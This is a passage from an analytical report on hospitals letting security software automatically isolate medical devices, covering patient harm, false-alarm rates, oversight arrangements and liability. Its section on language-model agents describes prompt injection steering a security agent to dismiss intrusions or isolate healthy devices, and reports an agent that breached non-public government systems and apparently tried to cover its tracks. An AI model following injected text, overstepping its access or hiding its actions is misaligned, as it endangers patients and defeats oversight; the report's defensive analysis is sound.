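Most of that time does not belong in *C*. If the review confirms an attack, staff would disconnect the machine under either policy, so the weeks of recovery result from the attack, not from isolating the machine 20 minutes earlier. The Vermont case matters more for alerts that staff cannot resolve quickly. If an investigator needs two days to decide whether the intensive care workstation is clean, a wrong isolation leaves the unit without its central screen for those two days.

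A narrower disconnection can leave more of an organisation working. When ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network in 2020, the network disconnected that hospital to protect the others. Radiologists there wrote orders and reports on paper, read images at the scanners and stored them on discs. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again. Siochi and colleagues do not report whether the attack would have reached the other hospitals, so the case is better evidence of the disconnection's harm than of its benefit.

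A supplier can also disconnect a service that hospitals rely on. After intruders broke into a cloud service in 2021, the radiotherapy equipment maker Elekta cut off access to it to stop malicious software from reaching customers. The attacks affected more than 40 health systems that stored data there, including Yale New Haven Health, whose staff downloaded each patient's treatment plan from the cloud. Siochi and colleagues report that more than 200 cancer patients could not get treatment at Yale for over a week.

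Yale gave priority to the cancer patients most likely to be harmed by the delay. Staff treated some of them in file mode and sent others to a nearby hospital with a matching machine. Yale also built its own local server, and its machines were treating patients through it within 13 to 20 days. Elekta may well have been right to act, since an infection at 40 health systems could have done more harm. But the supplier knew even less about patients' care than a hospital's own security analyst would, and it could not have known which patients were halfway through treatment.

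The two best-known national cases are harder to interpret. During the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, some uninfected English hospitals turned off email and other systems as a precaution. Ireland's health service switched off its computer systems during a cyberattack in May 2021. Like the US billing data, published totals rarely separate the effects of such precautions from those of the attack. Lung, for example, reports almost 20,000 cancelled appointments for WannaCry without dividing them between infected and uninfected hospitals.

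Straw and colleagues cite a study of five Irish patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by the 2021 attack. The risk to them was the same whether criminals or hospital staff had made the system unavailable. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding on a policy, though, because disconnecting less would reduce only the harm from its own precautions.

### Whether an automatic isolation has injured anyone

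The events above began with a timed scan, a false detection by antivirus software, a faulty update, or a human decision during an attack. None was an injury caused by isolation that AI software ordered. Such an injury may still have happened, because the usual sources could easily miss it.

Straw and colleagues designed their collection of reported harms to study cyberattacks, not disconnection. Their search terms described attacks and, on Reddit, named particular ones, such as Conti ransomware. Software can isolate a device by mistake when there is no attack, and a report of that might not use any of those terms. If software isolated a device during a real attack, the search might find the case, but readers would probably attribute the injury to the attack.

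Harm caused by an isolation is recorded as such only if someone connects it with the security software. An engineer who examined the patient monitor afterward would find nothing wrong. The nurse might know only that the central screen had gone dark for a while, and might report a network fault or a missed alarm. The security team would have a record of the isolation but might never learn what happened to the patient.

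Reporting is even less reliable during a large disruption. Straw and colleagues cite a review of attacks on intensive care units in India, which found no systematic data on near misses or patient outcomes during the downtime. Hospital-wide statistics are unlikely to make up for the missing data. Another study they cite found no difference in length of stay or deaths between years with and without a ransomware attack. If the effects of a whole attack can fail to show up in yearly averages, the effects of a 20-minute isolation almost certainly would too.

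Cases of harm have also had little time to appear. Microsoft's automatic device isolation dates only from May 2026, and an injury report can take months to reach a public database or a journal. Some other products have acted without human approval for longer, but their makers, such as ReliaQuest, write mostly about the attacks the products stopped.

A hospital could search for such injuries in its own records. The monitoring system described in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* keeps an audit log of every lost connection. Staff could match the times in that log with the security software's list of isolations, then check the affected patients' charts for missed alarms, late treatment or wrong doses. They would need to include isolations that did no harm to work out how often isolation causes injury. Even a few dozen cases would help the hospital estimate *C* from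 its own data instead of guessing.

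## How often would an automated defence be wrong?

Under the rule for proportionate response, software should isolate a device at once only if *p*, the probability that the alert is true, is high enough. Even with a very good detector, *p* can be low, because attacks on any particular device are rare.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 connected devices and its security software checks each of them once a day. An attacker compromises one device every 100 days on average. The software catches 95% of compromises on the day they happen, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy devices. These numbers are all invented.

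On an average day, the software raises 10 false alarms (0.1% of 10,000 devices) and 0.0095 true alerts (95% of 0.01 compromises). Only about one alert in 1,050 is therefore true, even though the software correctly classifies 99.9% of healthy devices and 95% of compromised ones. Over a year, staff would see about 3,650 false alarms and three or four true alerts.

The general formula is:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

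In this example, the base rate *b*, which is the chance that a given device is newly compromised on a given day, is one in a million. The software detects a share *d* of compromises and flags a share *f* of healthy devices. Cutting *f* changes the result far more than raising *d* from 95% to 100%, which would have little effect.

| False-alarm rate per device per day (*f*) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
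|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 0.09%, about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 0.9%, about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 1 every 10 days | 9%, about 1 in 12 |
| 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days | 49%, about 1 in 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an average alert would not justify isolating even the office printer in the earlier example, which required a 1% chance of an attack. At 0.001%, an average alert would justify isolating the printer or blocking file sharing on the bedside monitor, but the chance of an attack would still be far below the 80% needed to isolate the monitor.

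A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. If the software checked every device hourly and still wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy devices at each check, it would raise 240 false alarms a day instead of 10. A supplier that advertises a rate of 0.1% should therefore say whether it applies to a day, a check or a network connection.

These figures are averages over all alerts, and some alerts are much stronger evidence of an attack than others. A healthy device would almost never connect to a server that criminals are known to control, so an alert about such a connection could be right most of the time. The calculation is a better guide to alerts that report only unusual behaviour.

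Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about computer security in 2000, introducing it with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones.

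Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be true. If the system caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would still be true. But with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base rate in that office was 20 times the one assumed for the hospital, so the hospital's problem is harder.

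Better technology has not removed the problem. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Erbacher (2022) argues that the fallacy "remains in effect" and that people still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that models trained to recognise malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than expected, and traces the surplus to the base rate.

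They advise accepting the extra false alarms and having analysts sift through them, since stricter settings would miss more attacks. That is sensible for alerts that only go to an analyst. If each alert also disconnects a device, a false alarm may harm a patient before any analyst sees it. A hospital may therefore want two settings for the same detector, a sensitive one to notify people and a much stricter one to isolate devices.

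### When several alerts agree

A second sign of attack can raise *p* a great deal if harmless events rarely produce both signs. The workstation in the intensive care unit contacted a new internet address and then tried to open shared folders elsewhere. Suppose the first sign alone has a 1 in 1,050 chance of indicating an attack, and the second appears in 95% of real attacks but only 0.1% of false alarms. With both signs, the chance of an attack rises to about 47%.

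But the two signs may have the same harmless cause. An engineer installing an update might make the workstation contact a new address and also open folders on other machines. If the second sign accompanies one in five false alarms, the chance of a real attack when both signs appear is still less than 0.5%. A second detector that reacts to the same event as the first therefore adds little evidence, and a designer has to know how often the signs coincide when nothing is wrong.

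A real outbreak raises the base rate, so a larger share of alerts would be true. If an attacker compromised 20 devices in the invented hospital in one day, the software would raise about 19 true alerts and 10 false ones, so 66% would be true. With 100 compromised devices, 91% would be true. The software can detect signs of an outbreak by counting alerts. If false alarms are independent of one another and average 10 a day, 29 false alarms in one day would almost never occur by chance.

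During an outbreak, the software could reasonably act on evidence that it should ignore on a quiet day. It could also give more weight to alerts on devices that have just communicated with a machine known to be compromised. Both approaches help least with the first machine an attacker takes over, because there are no other alerts to support the first one, even though stopping the attack there would protect the most devices.

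*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem for a company monitoring its computer users. If the company acts on every signal, the many false alarms make its policy expensive, and if it ignores them all, the detector is useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. In a hospital, any wait is risky because an attacker can use it to reach another machine.

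### Unusual but harmless behaviour

Anomaly detectors flag unusual behaviour, which in a hospital can have a legitimate cause. After a major road accident, scanners may send many more images than usual and staff may log in on wards where they don't normally work. A newly delivered ventilator has no past behaviour to compare with. A machine for a rare procedure may sit unused for months and then contact a server it didn't contact during a 30-day reference period.

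False alarms caused by emergencies are especially harmful because that is when patients most need the equipment. The calculation above treats *p* and *C*, the harm of disconnection, as unrelated, but the same emergency might lower *p* and raise *C*. A detector with a tolerable false-alarm rate over a year could therefore still make most of its errors when disconnection would do the most harm.

Workarounds make errors more likely. Preuveneers told Zorz that hospitals have learned people work around controls that get in their way. A nurse who uses a colleague's open session to save time may look much like an intruder using a stolen account. Break-glass access also departs from the usual pattern, and software may have little other evidence for judging whether it is legitimate.

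Many medical devices produce regular traffic, which should keep false alarms down. An intensive care workstation, however, is harder to model than an infusion pump because its behaviour depends on the people using it. A hospital would therefore need separate false-alarm rates for pumps and workstations, as an average could hide a poor result for either.

Clinical readings and settings are also hard for a detector to judge. Medical devices must operate across a wide range of values because patients' bodies differ, as Puder, Zink and colleagues at the medical-equipment maker Getinge and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology point out. A simple limit that suits adults could produce constant alarms on a children's ward. Even when a reading is abnormal for a particular patient, the patient may be deteriorating, a sensor may have slipped, or an attacker may have altered the data, and it may not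 be possible to tell which from the reading alone.

Some researchers try to take context into account. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop AI technique to protect medical devices from anomalous instructions* describes work by Tom Mahler, a doctoral researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, on the instructions a computer sends to a device's physical parts. One layer of the system checks for instructions that are unlikely in any context, such as a radiation dose 100 times the typical one. Another checks for values that are normal in general but wrong in context. The first kind of error is easier to act on, because hardly any patient could need such a dose. Blocking that instruction would also interfere with care less than isolating the whole scanner.

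Bursts of ordinary traffic caused false alarms in a recent test outside health care. *SweepSketch* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that spread a flood of traffic across many addresses. In about eight hours of harmless traffic, the detector had 10 separate episodes of false alarms, or 1.24 an hour, all on one block of network addresses. Legitimate bursts had reached 3,346 packets in a measuring period, at least six times the detector's baseline. On 28 hours of harmless traffic from connected devices, the rate was 1.36 episodes an hour.

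At that pace, a hospital would have about 30 episodes a day. The figures cannot be applied directly to hospitals, because the detector looks for only one kind of attack and was tested on different networks. Claims about reliability also depend heavily on what researchers count. In the eight-hour test, 1,164 raw alarms became 44 alarms after filtering and 10 episodes after grouping.

### Results on medical-device data

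Published detection rates for medical devices are high. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026), a review, reports a lightweight detector with 99.9% accuracy on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a dataset of medical-device traffic. Another framework in the review, tested on ToN-IoT, a general dataset of traffic from connected devices, had a detection rate of 99.98% and a precision of 96.98%.

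Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which makes it a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. In the invented hospital, software that never raised an alarm would miss every attack but still be right on 999,999 of every million daily checks. Its accuracy would be 99.9999%, higher than that of any detector in the review.

Precision is more informative, but it depends on how many attacks the test data contain. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with recall, the share of attacks found, and warns that both can mislead if a dataset contains too many attacks. If half of the samples in a test were attacks, a precision of 96.98% would mean that the detector flagged about 3% of the harmless samples. If it also flagged 3% of healthy devices each day, the invented hospital would have more than 300 false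 alarms daily, and only about one alert in 31,000 would indicate a real attack.

The datasets also differ from a hospital ward in their devices and traffic. *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026) describes CICIoMT2024, a widely available set of traffic from 40 devices, 15 of them simulated. The devices include a baby monitor, a sleep-tracking ring and a heart-rate armband. Many of its attacks are floods of traffic, which should be easier to detect than an intruder quietly using a stolen password.

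The MedSec-25 dataset follows the usual course of a hospital attack more closely. According to *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026), the dataset's makers built a network of small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers with sensors for signals such as heart rhythm and breathing. They then staged an attack in four phases: exploring the network, gaining first access, moving between machines and stealing data. The dataset contains 554,534 samples of harmless and malicious traffic. A detector trained on them could learn to recognise each phase, but the test network does not reproduce a real hospital's years of software updates, repairs, emergencies and improvised practice.

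Few of these datasets link an attack to its effect on a patient's readings. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) notes that CICIoMT2024 has no physiological signals, while WUSTL-EHMS-2020 has a small set of summary values but no continuous waveforms. It attributes the lack of real cases to the fact that attacks which alter medical data are uncommon, legally reportable and unsafe to stage in a clinic. Researchers therefore usually add artificial attacks to genuine recordings, so any precision they report depends on how many attacks they chose to add.

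A detector's false-alarm rate may also be misleadingly low if the detector is tested under nearly the same conditions it was trained in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, raised this objection to an early evaluation in which developers had received training data very similar to the test data. The low false-alarm rates might not have held on a different network. For a fairer test, a hospital could run a detector for several months on wards not used in its training, without letting it act, and count the devices it would have isolated while they were in use.

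Such a trial would measure false alarms well but detection poorly, because at one compromise every 100 days, six months would include about two real cases. The hospital could also test detection with harmless simulated attacks on spare equipment, but real attacks might not resemble them.

### What vendors' accuracy figures measure

On its page for hospitals, ReliaQuest says its AI security platform has a "production accuracy" of 99.4%. The company does not define a correct result there, describe the sample or name anyone outside the company who checked the figure. The figure appears in a passage about how the platform divides each investigation into hundreds of small tasks and assigns a separate agent to each.

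If 99.4% is the accuracy of a single task, a whole investigation could be much less reliable. If errors are independent, an investigation with 100 tasks would be free of errors only about 55% of the time. The share of wrong verdicts could be lower than 45%, because some errors would not affect the verdict and later agents might correct others. ReliaQuest argues that accuracy improves when no single agent is responsible for the whole decision, but that depends on whether the agents check one another or build on one another's mistakes.

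If the figure instead refers to final verdicts, the base rate matters again. Suppose 6 in 1,000 alerts are true. A system that dismissed all 1,000 as harmless would be right 994 times, which is also 99.4% accuracy. ReliaQuest's system presumably does better than that, but the percentage does not prove it.

Microsoft's claim of 99% precision for automatic containment is more useful, because precision is the share of actions that are correct. To match it while still catching 95% of compromises, the invented hospital's system could take only one wrongful action about every 28 years. Microsoft's software could reach high precision more easily by acting only on the clearest cases, but it would then leave more attacks for people to handle. Frequent errors on clinical workstations would also barely lower the figure if those workstations made up a small enough share of containments.

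Some vendors report the number of alerts instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Caring for cybersecurity at one of Belgium's leading hospitals* claims a 50% reduction in alerts at AZ Vesalius, a hospital with 326 beds and more than 3,000 connected medical and other devices. Fewer alerts would save analysts time, but the reduction could come from removing false alarms, merging several alerts into one or missing real attacks. Even if it came entirely from removing false alarms, halving them in the invented hospital would raise precision only from one in 1,050 to about one in 530.

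A hospital deciding whether to allow isolation would learn more from a supplier's record on clinical devices alone. The record should give the number of devices and days observed, the isolations that staff later judged mistaken, and the attacks that the software missed. Someone other than the supplier should make those judgements. ReliaQuest already keeps records of staff overriding its system. These could be a starting point, but staff may override a correct alert because of a patient's needs.

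### Attackers who provoke an isolation

These rates all describe accidental errors. An attacker might also cause an error deliberately, by making a healthy device look compromised so that the hospital's own software disconnects it. The attacker would not have to control the device or defeat its protections. Automatic isolation could therefore give an intruder on a hospital's network another way to deny care.

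A low false-alarm rate in testing does not protect against an attacker who deliberately triggers false alarms, because the attacker chooses the conditions under which the detector fails. Axelsson expected attackers to target intrusion detection systems more as more organisations adopted them. In the same paper, Axelsson mentions the opposite danger, that an attacker may gradually train a learning detector to accept malicious behaviour as normal.

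It is unclear how often criminals would deliberately trigger alarms to get medical devices isolated. A group that wants a ransom can disable machines more directly by encrypting them, and triggering alarms draws attention to its presence. The tactic would make more sense for someone who wants to disrupt care or distract the security team from another part of the network.

Hospitals can reduce the risk without knowing which method an attacker would use. Before isolating a device, the software could require evidence from two sources that one intruder is unlikely to control together, and use a narrower block when only one source provides evidence. Limiting how many devices the software may isolate would contain the damage, but an attacker could use up the limit on false targets and leave the compromised machines connected. The software should therefore alert a person immediately when it reaches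 the limit, and should still be able to apply narrower blocks.

### The same mistake on every ward

The base-rate calculation gives an average number of false alarms but doesn't show whether they happen together. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the invented hospital has about 36 a year. If they are spread out, the system wrongly isolates one device about every ten days, and nurses could probably cope. If they all come from one software update that changes how a popular bedside monitor communicates, the system isolates 36 monitors at once, and nurses might not be able to cope.

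Alerts are more credible during an outbreak, but clustered errors can be mistaken for one. The software might treat 36 simultaneous alerts as strong confirmation of an attack when all 36 result from the same mistake. If it also required less evidence as alerts accumulated, it would then isolate still more monitors. In *SweepSketch*'s eight-hour test, every raw alarm fell on a single block of addresses, so concentrated false alarms are a practical concern.

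Designers can look for a shared harmless cause before counting alerts as independent. If all the flagged devices are the same model and began behaving differently just after an update, the update is a likely explanation, but an attacker could also be exploiting a flaw in that model, as the FDA warned about the Contec monitors. In that situation, the software could block the new traffic on all the monitors without interrupting their usual feeds to the central screen while someone contacts the manufacturer.

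If many hospitals use the same detection model, a mistake can also affect many of them at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. Using different products could reduce this risk, but one hospital would gain little from running two detectors that were trained on similar data and make similar errors.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can make a further kind of error because attackers can influence the text it reads when investigating an alert, such as emails, file names and log entries. If that text contains what looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it, which is known as prompt injection. The agent might then dismiss a real intrusion or isolate a healthy device, and its written explanation could still sound convincing to an analyst.

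Hospitals have begun to use AI agents widely enough for their error rate to matter. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in health care. In the survey, 28% of organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. It also found that 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, is a security company and stands to benefit from concern about these risks. Most of the agents in the survey presumably do clinical or administrative work, so it does not show how often security agents make mistakes.

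Bettelheim also reports that experts warn an outsider could use injected prompts to take over an agent working under a physician's supervision, then look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. They describe this as a possibility, not something that has already happened. If it did happen, security software might have good reason to disable the agent's account, but doing so could also stop legitimate work the ward depends on.

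Agents can exceed their authority without an attacker's help. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network that held information on the country's universal health programme. The agent also appeared to try to cover its tracks, according to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites. The agent was not defending a network, so the case gives no error rate for automated isolation. But it shows that an agent with a harmless assignment may take actions nobody asked for, and a security agent would start with far more power over a hospital's network.

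An older case shows how a leftover permission can cause harm. In 2024, Otter's meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A security agent could similarly keep permission to isolate a ward's machines long after the reason for it had passed.

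Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving agents credentials that allow only a particular task for a specified time. A hospital could let an agent investigate freely but leave any isolation to a separate program with fixed rules. The program would not isolate a protected device, whatever the agent concluded, and it would keep its own log that the agent could not alter. An injected instruction could still produce a bad recommendation, but it could not by itself disconnect the workstation in intensive care.

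## Can people oversee these decisions, and who answers for them?

Fixed rules can stop security software from disconnecting a protected device, but people still have to write the rules, answer the phone and correct mistakes. Clinicians and engineers can exercise their judgement months ahead, when they agree the rules, or a hospital can ask for human judgement before each action, during a short waiting period, or just after the action. Staff on duty at night have to do different things under each option.

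### The 3 a.m. alert under four arrangements

Suppose the alert about the intensive care workstation appears at 3:00 and the software takes two minutes to reach a verdict, about as long as Microsoft's software took at QNET. The other times in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Who gets a call or message | What they can see | When the software acts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
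| Approval before each action | The analyst, who then phones the nurse in charge | The analyst sees the evidence, the nurse sees the patients | 3:15, if both answer promptly | The workstation stays connected |
| Veto period | Both, at 3:02 | The nurse sees a warning and a countdown, the analyst sees the evidence so far | 3:05 | The software isolates the workstation |
| Action first, rapid review | Both, at 3:02 | The nurse sees a dark screen and a message, the analyst sees the evidence | 3:02 | The workstation stays isolated until a time limit expires |
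| Rules agreed in advance | Whoever the rule names | Whatever the rule tells the software to send | 3:02 for a block on file sharing, later for isolation | The rule's default applies |

Under the approval arrangement, the analyst needs a few minutes to read the evidence and a few more to reach someone on the unit. A delay by either person holds up the decision.

A veto period keeps the delay short and gives the ward time to prepare. Whether it is better than isolating at once depends partly on how likely someone is to see the warning. Let *r* be that probability, *C* the harm of an unannounced disconnection, *C*′ the smaller harm if the nurse has prepared, and *W* the harm that a real attack would do during the wait. If *p* is the probability that the alert is true, the wait is worthwhile when:

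*r*(*C* − *C*′) > *pW*

In the earlier example of the monitor in a closed side room, *C* was 80 units, or 5 with a nurse at the bedside, and a real attack would do 100 units of harm in 20 minutes. If that harm builds up evenly, waiting three minutes during a real attack adds 15 units. With an even chance that the nurse sees the warning, the wait lowers *C* by 37.5 units on average and is worthwhile even if the attack is certain. If the chance is only one in ten, the wait lowers *C* by 7.5 units on average and is worthwhile only when *p* is below 50%. However, harm may not build up evenly. Once an attacker has started encrypting files, most of the 100 units of harm could occur within three minutes.

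Isolating the workstation before the analyst reviews the decision is the fastest arrangement, but if she is unsure, the workstation stays disconnected, because she may not want to be the person who let an attacker back in. It would have stayed connected if the system had needed her approval first. A review therefore needs a deadline and a default, such as restoring the monitors' signals after 20 minutes unless the analyst has found further evidence of an attack.

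Rules agreed in advance let clinicians influence the decision even if they are asleep when it is made. For this workstation, the rules might allow an immediate block on file sharing but require the nurse in charge to confirm that staff are at the beds before isolation. Help Net Security's *Yes, but securely* (2026) describes a similar division at the Istituto Nazionale Tumori, an Italian cancer hospital and research institute. Rocco Saviano, its director of digital transformation, says that policies govern standard decisions, while complex ones involve clinical, scientific, IT, security, privacy and management staff. Such a group is well suited to writing rules, but it is unlikely to assemble within minutes at night.

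Written rules also go out of date. A rule that was safe when written may become dangerous if the unit moves the workstation or changes its night staffing. Each rule needs an owner and a review date, and a change of location or use should prompt an earlier review.

A hospital can use different arrangements for different devices. Its rules could let software isolate office computers before staff review the decision, let the ward veto the isolation of an idle scanner, and require approval before a monitor in use is isolated. The hospital would then need enough staff to handle the approvals and reviews its rules require.

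### How well people oversee automated decisions

Alert overload is the most obvious threat to human oversight. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security operations centre staff, who said that many alarms correctly detected behaviour that had a legitimate explanation. An analyst cannot dismiss such an alarm as a technical error and has to find out what the person or machine was doing, which in a hospital may mean phoning a ward.

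The invented hospital's 10 false alarms a day would take up two and a half hours of an analyst's time, at 15 minutes each. If each alarm also required a call to one of 30 wards, the average ward would get a call every three days, almost always about a false alarm. Nurses, who already deal with frequent alarms from patient monitors, might start giving the quickest answer instead of checking the beds.

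People may also defer to the software, and some of the clearest evidence for this comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from about 82% to 46%.

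Reading a mammogram is different from judging an intrusion, and an analyst can often gather more evidence. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a tired analyst would catch most wrong recommendations, especially if the software presents a confident verdict with one button for approval. A hospital can check this in its own records. If analysts approve 95% of recommended isolations but investigators later find that only half of the alerts were true, the analysts are catching few of the mistakes. The hospital could also add test cases with a wrong recommendation and count how many the analysts reject.

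The nurse is less likely to defer to the software on their part of the decision, because the software doesn't assess whether anyone is watching the central screen. This is another reason to ask the ward only about patients and staffing.

Direct evidence on response times at night is scarce. When the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers at ECU Health, the technology executive on call learned of it more than two hours after the first reports. A silent alert about one workstation could wait longer, because it is easier to miss than crashed screens. But an analyst on shift in a security operations centre should notice an alert sooner than an executive asleep at home.

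No published study appears to have measured how long a ward takes to answer a security call at 3 a.m. Hospitals could measure this cheaply by placing test calls on random nights and recording how long it takes to get a usable answer. They could then use those times to calculate *r* for a veto period of any length.

Few hospitals seem to run exercises large enough to reveal such problems. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a 2026 survey by Black Book Research of 284 people who buy security for European hospitals. Only a quarter said their organisation had simulated a full clinical outage in the past 12 months. Another 32% said it had never run one or had only done tabletop exercises, or did not know when the last exercise took place. Boards may not notice the gap, because only 31% of respondents said their board received measures tied to the continuity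 of care, while 78% said it received general updates on security risk.

### Letting the ward restore a connection

Break-glass access lets clinicians into a system immediately, with an audit afterward. A similar control for devices isolated by software could let a nurse restore the connection without waiting for an analyst's approval.

The case for such a control is that staff find workarounds when a safeguard slows urgent work. Markatos told Help Net Security that these workarounds create a far greater risk than the safeguard prevents, and that a safeguard that fails under emergency pressure needs redesigning. If a nurse has no approved way to bring back the central screen, somebody may plug the workstation into another network socket. This might restore the patients' readings, but it might also restore the attacker's access to the rest of the hospital, and the security team might not know.

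However, reconnecting a device is riskier than opening a record. A clinician who opens a record without good reason mainly harms one patient's privacy, and an audit can identify who did it. A nurse who reconnects a compromised workstation may expose every ward to ransomware, which a later audit cannot undo. The ward's control should therefore restore only the connections needed for patient care. In the intensive care unit, it would let the monitors' signals reach the workstation but keep blocking file sharing and traffic to outside addresses.

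Such a control would need several other features:

- It has to work without the connection that the software has cut, for example through a physical switch on the unit or a separate phone line.
- Any qualified nurse on the unit should be able to use it in seconds, with a badge instead of a password that only a manager knows.
- An attacker on the network should not be able to trigger it, which is another reason to require someone's physical presence.
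- It should alert the analyst at once and expire after a set time unless she extends it.
- The software must not isolate the device again on the same evidence, or the nurse and the software could keep reversing each other.
- Staff need a reminder to check alarm limits and other settings when the device reconnects.

Partial restoration also depends on how the hospital isolated the device. A firewall can readmit one kind of traffic, but turning a switch port back on restores all of it. A hospital that wants a ward-side control would therefore have to choose a reversible, selective form of isolation beforehand. The control would also do little good if malware had corrupted the workstation, since the screen might show false readings. If the analyst has evidence of such corruption, the safer course is to keep the workstation disconnected and send staff to check patients at the bedside.

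Existing standards and budgets offer some support for a reconnect button, though neither provides for one specifically. IEC (2012), a technical report on the security of networked medical devices, lists emergency access among the capabilities that manufacturers and hospitals should discuss. In the Black Book survey, two-thirds of buyers were investing in identity and access tools, a category that includes break-glass access. But those tools mostly help people get into systems, and a ward nurse normally could not use the security console that releases an isolated computer.

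A hospital should also tell staff in advance that it will not punish them for using the control in good faith. Otherwise a junior nurse at 3 a.m. may hesitate to override a security decision, even when a patient needs the screen.

### Who is responsible for a wrong isolation

Suppose the software isolates the workstation by mistake, nobody sees an alarm and a patient dies. Four organisations may have contributed. The hospital may have listed the workstation as an office computer. The security vendor's detector may have misclassified a routine update as an attack. An outside security centre may have left the alert unread for an hour. The device manufacturer may never have told the hospital which connections the workstation needed.

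A sensible starting point is to make each party answer for what it controls. Courts may divide liability differently, depending on contracts and national law.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Which devices the software may isolate, the device list, staffing and fallbacks | Turning on isolation without checking its effect on care |
| Security vendor | Detection methods, default settings and updates | Faulty detections, faulty updates and misleading claims about accuracy |
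| Outside security centre | Reviews, approvals and releases during its shift | Slow reviews and actions beyond its authority |
| Device manufacturer | How the device behaves offline and what its documentation covers | Missing or wrong information about network needs |

IEC 80001-1, an international standard on managing the risks of networks that include medical devices, supports part of this division. *Pathways, technology and the patient* explains that the standard mainly addresses the accountable hospital organisation, but also gives duties to the makers of medical devices and other health software. Device makers have to supply instructions for safe installation and use, and their documentation should also cover the network characteristics a device requires and any known incompatibilities or restrictions. A hospital that never received this information could reasonably hold the manufacturer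 partly responsible. A hospital that received it and ignored it, as happened with the antivirus settings in the Merge Hemo case, would be mostly at fault itself.

The security vendor's duties are less clear. A general product for business computers may not count as health software, so the standard may give its maker no specific duties. The hospital would then have to set them by contract. It could require the vendor to test new detection rules at a few sites before releasing them widely, report known errors on clinical devices, and hand over its logs after an incident.

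Analysts at an outside security centre may never have seen the hospital they protect. Bezanson, the lawyer quoted in *Prepare Now for Critical Device Security Incidents*, thinks hospitals that outsourced their security may find it harder to prepare for attacks on medical devices than those with an experienced internal team. In the same article, Brian Wrozek of the security company Optiv suggests contracts that require suppliers to take part in drills and respond in an emergency. For automatic isolation, the contract should also state who may release a device at night, how quickly they must review an alert, and which ward number they should call.

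Hospitals should be careful not to blame whichever analyst is on shift. An analyst who has three minutes to decide, a high-confidence verdict from the software and no view of the ward has little real control over the result. Her name is on the approval, but the people who set the time limit and chose what she could see may have made the more important decisions months earlier.

At the London workshop, Straw and colleagues found that clinicians and manufacturers had differing views on reporting, monitoring after sale and professional liability, even for ordinary device failures. Manufacturers said they sometimes take a device back and try to reproduce a fault, but often attribute it to unknown factors. An isolated device would be especially hard to diagnose this way because it may have had no fault.

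### What the standards and laws require

None of the main laws or standards expressly requires a clinical safety assessment before a hospital turns on automatic isolation. IEC 80001-1 and England's clinical safety standard, DCB0160, come closest. US reporting duties apply only after a patient has come to harm, and the EU's AI Act probably does not treat most of this software as high-risk.

IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021), the current edition of IEC 80001-1, covers risk management before, during and after an organisation connects a health IT system to its infrastructure. It treats safety, effectiveness and security together. A hospital that follows it would have good reason to assess automatic isolation before using it, because a security measure that blanks a central screen also affects safety and effectiveness. The standard has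 clauses on assigning roles and accountabilities, on configuration, and on operation and maintenance, but their headings don't mention automated response. Its guidance on device documentation also covers network ports, data flows and security exclusions, which a hospital would need to write its isolation rules.

A hospital would be legally bound to follow the standard only if a law, regulator or contract required it. IEC issues its publications as recommendations for international use, so the word "shall" in the text marks a requirement for complying with the standard.

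DCB0160 applies to organisations in England that deploy and use health IT systems. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* bases coverage on whether a product is used to influence, support or manage patients' direct care in real time or close to it. Security software is not meant to do this, but it may influence care when it isolates a patient monitor. NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions* defines a health IT system as a product that provides electronic information for health or social care. A tool that supplies information about suspicious computers does not fit this definition well, so on a literal reading the standard probably does not cover it.

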